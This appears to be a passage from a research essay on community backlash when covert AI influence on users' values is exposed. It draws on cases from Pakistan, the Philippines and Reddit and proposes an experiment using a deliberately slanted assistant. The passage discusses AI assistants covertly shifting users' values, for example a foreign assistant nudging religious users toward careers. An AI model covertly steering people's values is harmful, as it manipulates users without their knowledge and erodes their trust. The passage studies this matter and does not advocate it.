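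The study can't fully separate the effect of the news from the effect of the Taliban's campaign, since the campaign was a response to the news. In their summary of the research, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021) conclude that groups that have a reason to spread mistrust can magnify the effects of such events. This would help explain why the fall was larger where Islamist parties were popular. People there may have already distrusted the United States more, or listened more to those who interpreted the ruse for them.

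### How a leader could spread the grievance

Exposure could harden a group's identity even if none of the people the AI influenced return to their old values. Suppose a foreign company's assistant is popular in a religious region and leads its users to care slightly more about their careers. A newspaper reveals this, and a preacher tells his congregation that foreigners have been turning their children against their families. The local government proposes a ban. A father who has never used the assistant forbids it at home and signs his daughter up for religious classes. His son, who has used it for a year, still wants a job abroad.

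The father's response would resemble that of the German-speaking parents in Ohio, who seem to have taught at home what the schools had dropped. He could react this way even if the assistant hadn't influenced anybody and the company hadn't meant it to. A leader could provoke the same reaction with a false accusation if people believed it.

Some evidence supports parts of this story. People can feel reactance when they read about a restriction on somebody else, and in Pakistan an organized movement used an exposed deception for its own purposes. Marcos presented the Philippine campaign as a matter of national security, and Reddit's moderators defended the character of their forum. But none of the studies of these cases measured whether people became more attached to their religion, nation or community after the exposure.

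Leaders can also keep a scandal small. The Philippine foreign ministry had reasons to be careful because the country relies on the United States for military support against China. A religious leader who uses the same assistant to write sermons might not want to denounce it. A government that sponsored the influence could use friendly media to deny it or argue that it was for the public's good.

There is very little direct evidence about AI: ratings of hypothetical campaigns, an experiment with national labels in which nobody exposed any influence, and one scandal on a forum whose members enjoy arguing. The case from Pakistan was measured better but involved no AI, and researchers may have studied it partly because the reaction was so dramatic. Exposures that provoke little reaction are less likely to be studied.

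Researchers could test the leader's role fairly easily. They could have people use a slanted assistant for several weeks, then randomly assign them to read either a plain news report about the slant or the same report plus a statement from a religious or national leader calling the slant an attack on their community. Family members who had never used the assistant could read the same reports. Measuring everyone's values, group identity and willingness to punish the sponsor would show whether a community can turn against an AI while the people it influenced keep their changed values.
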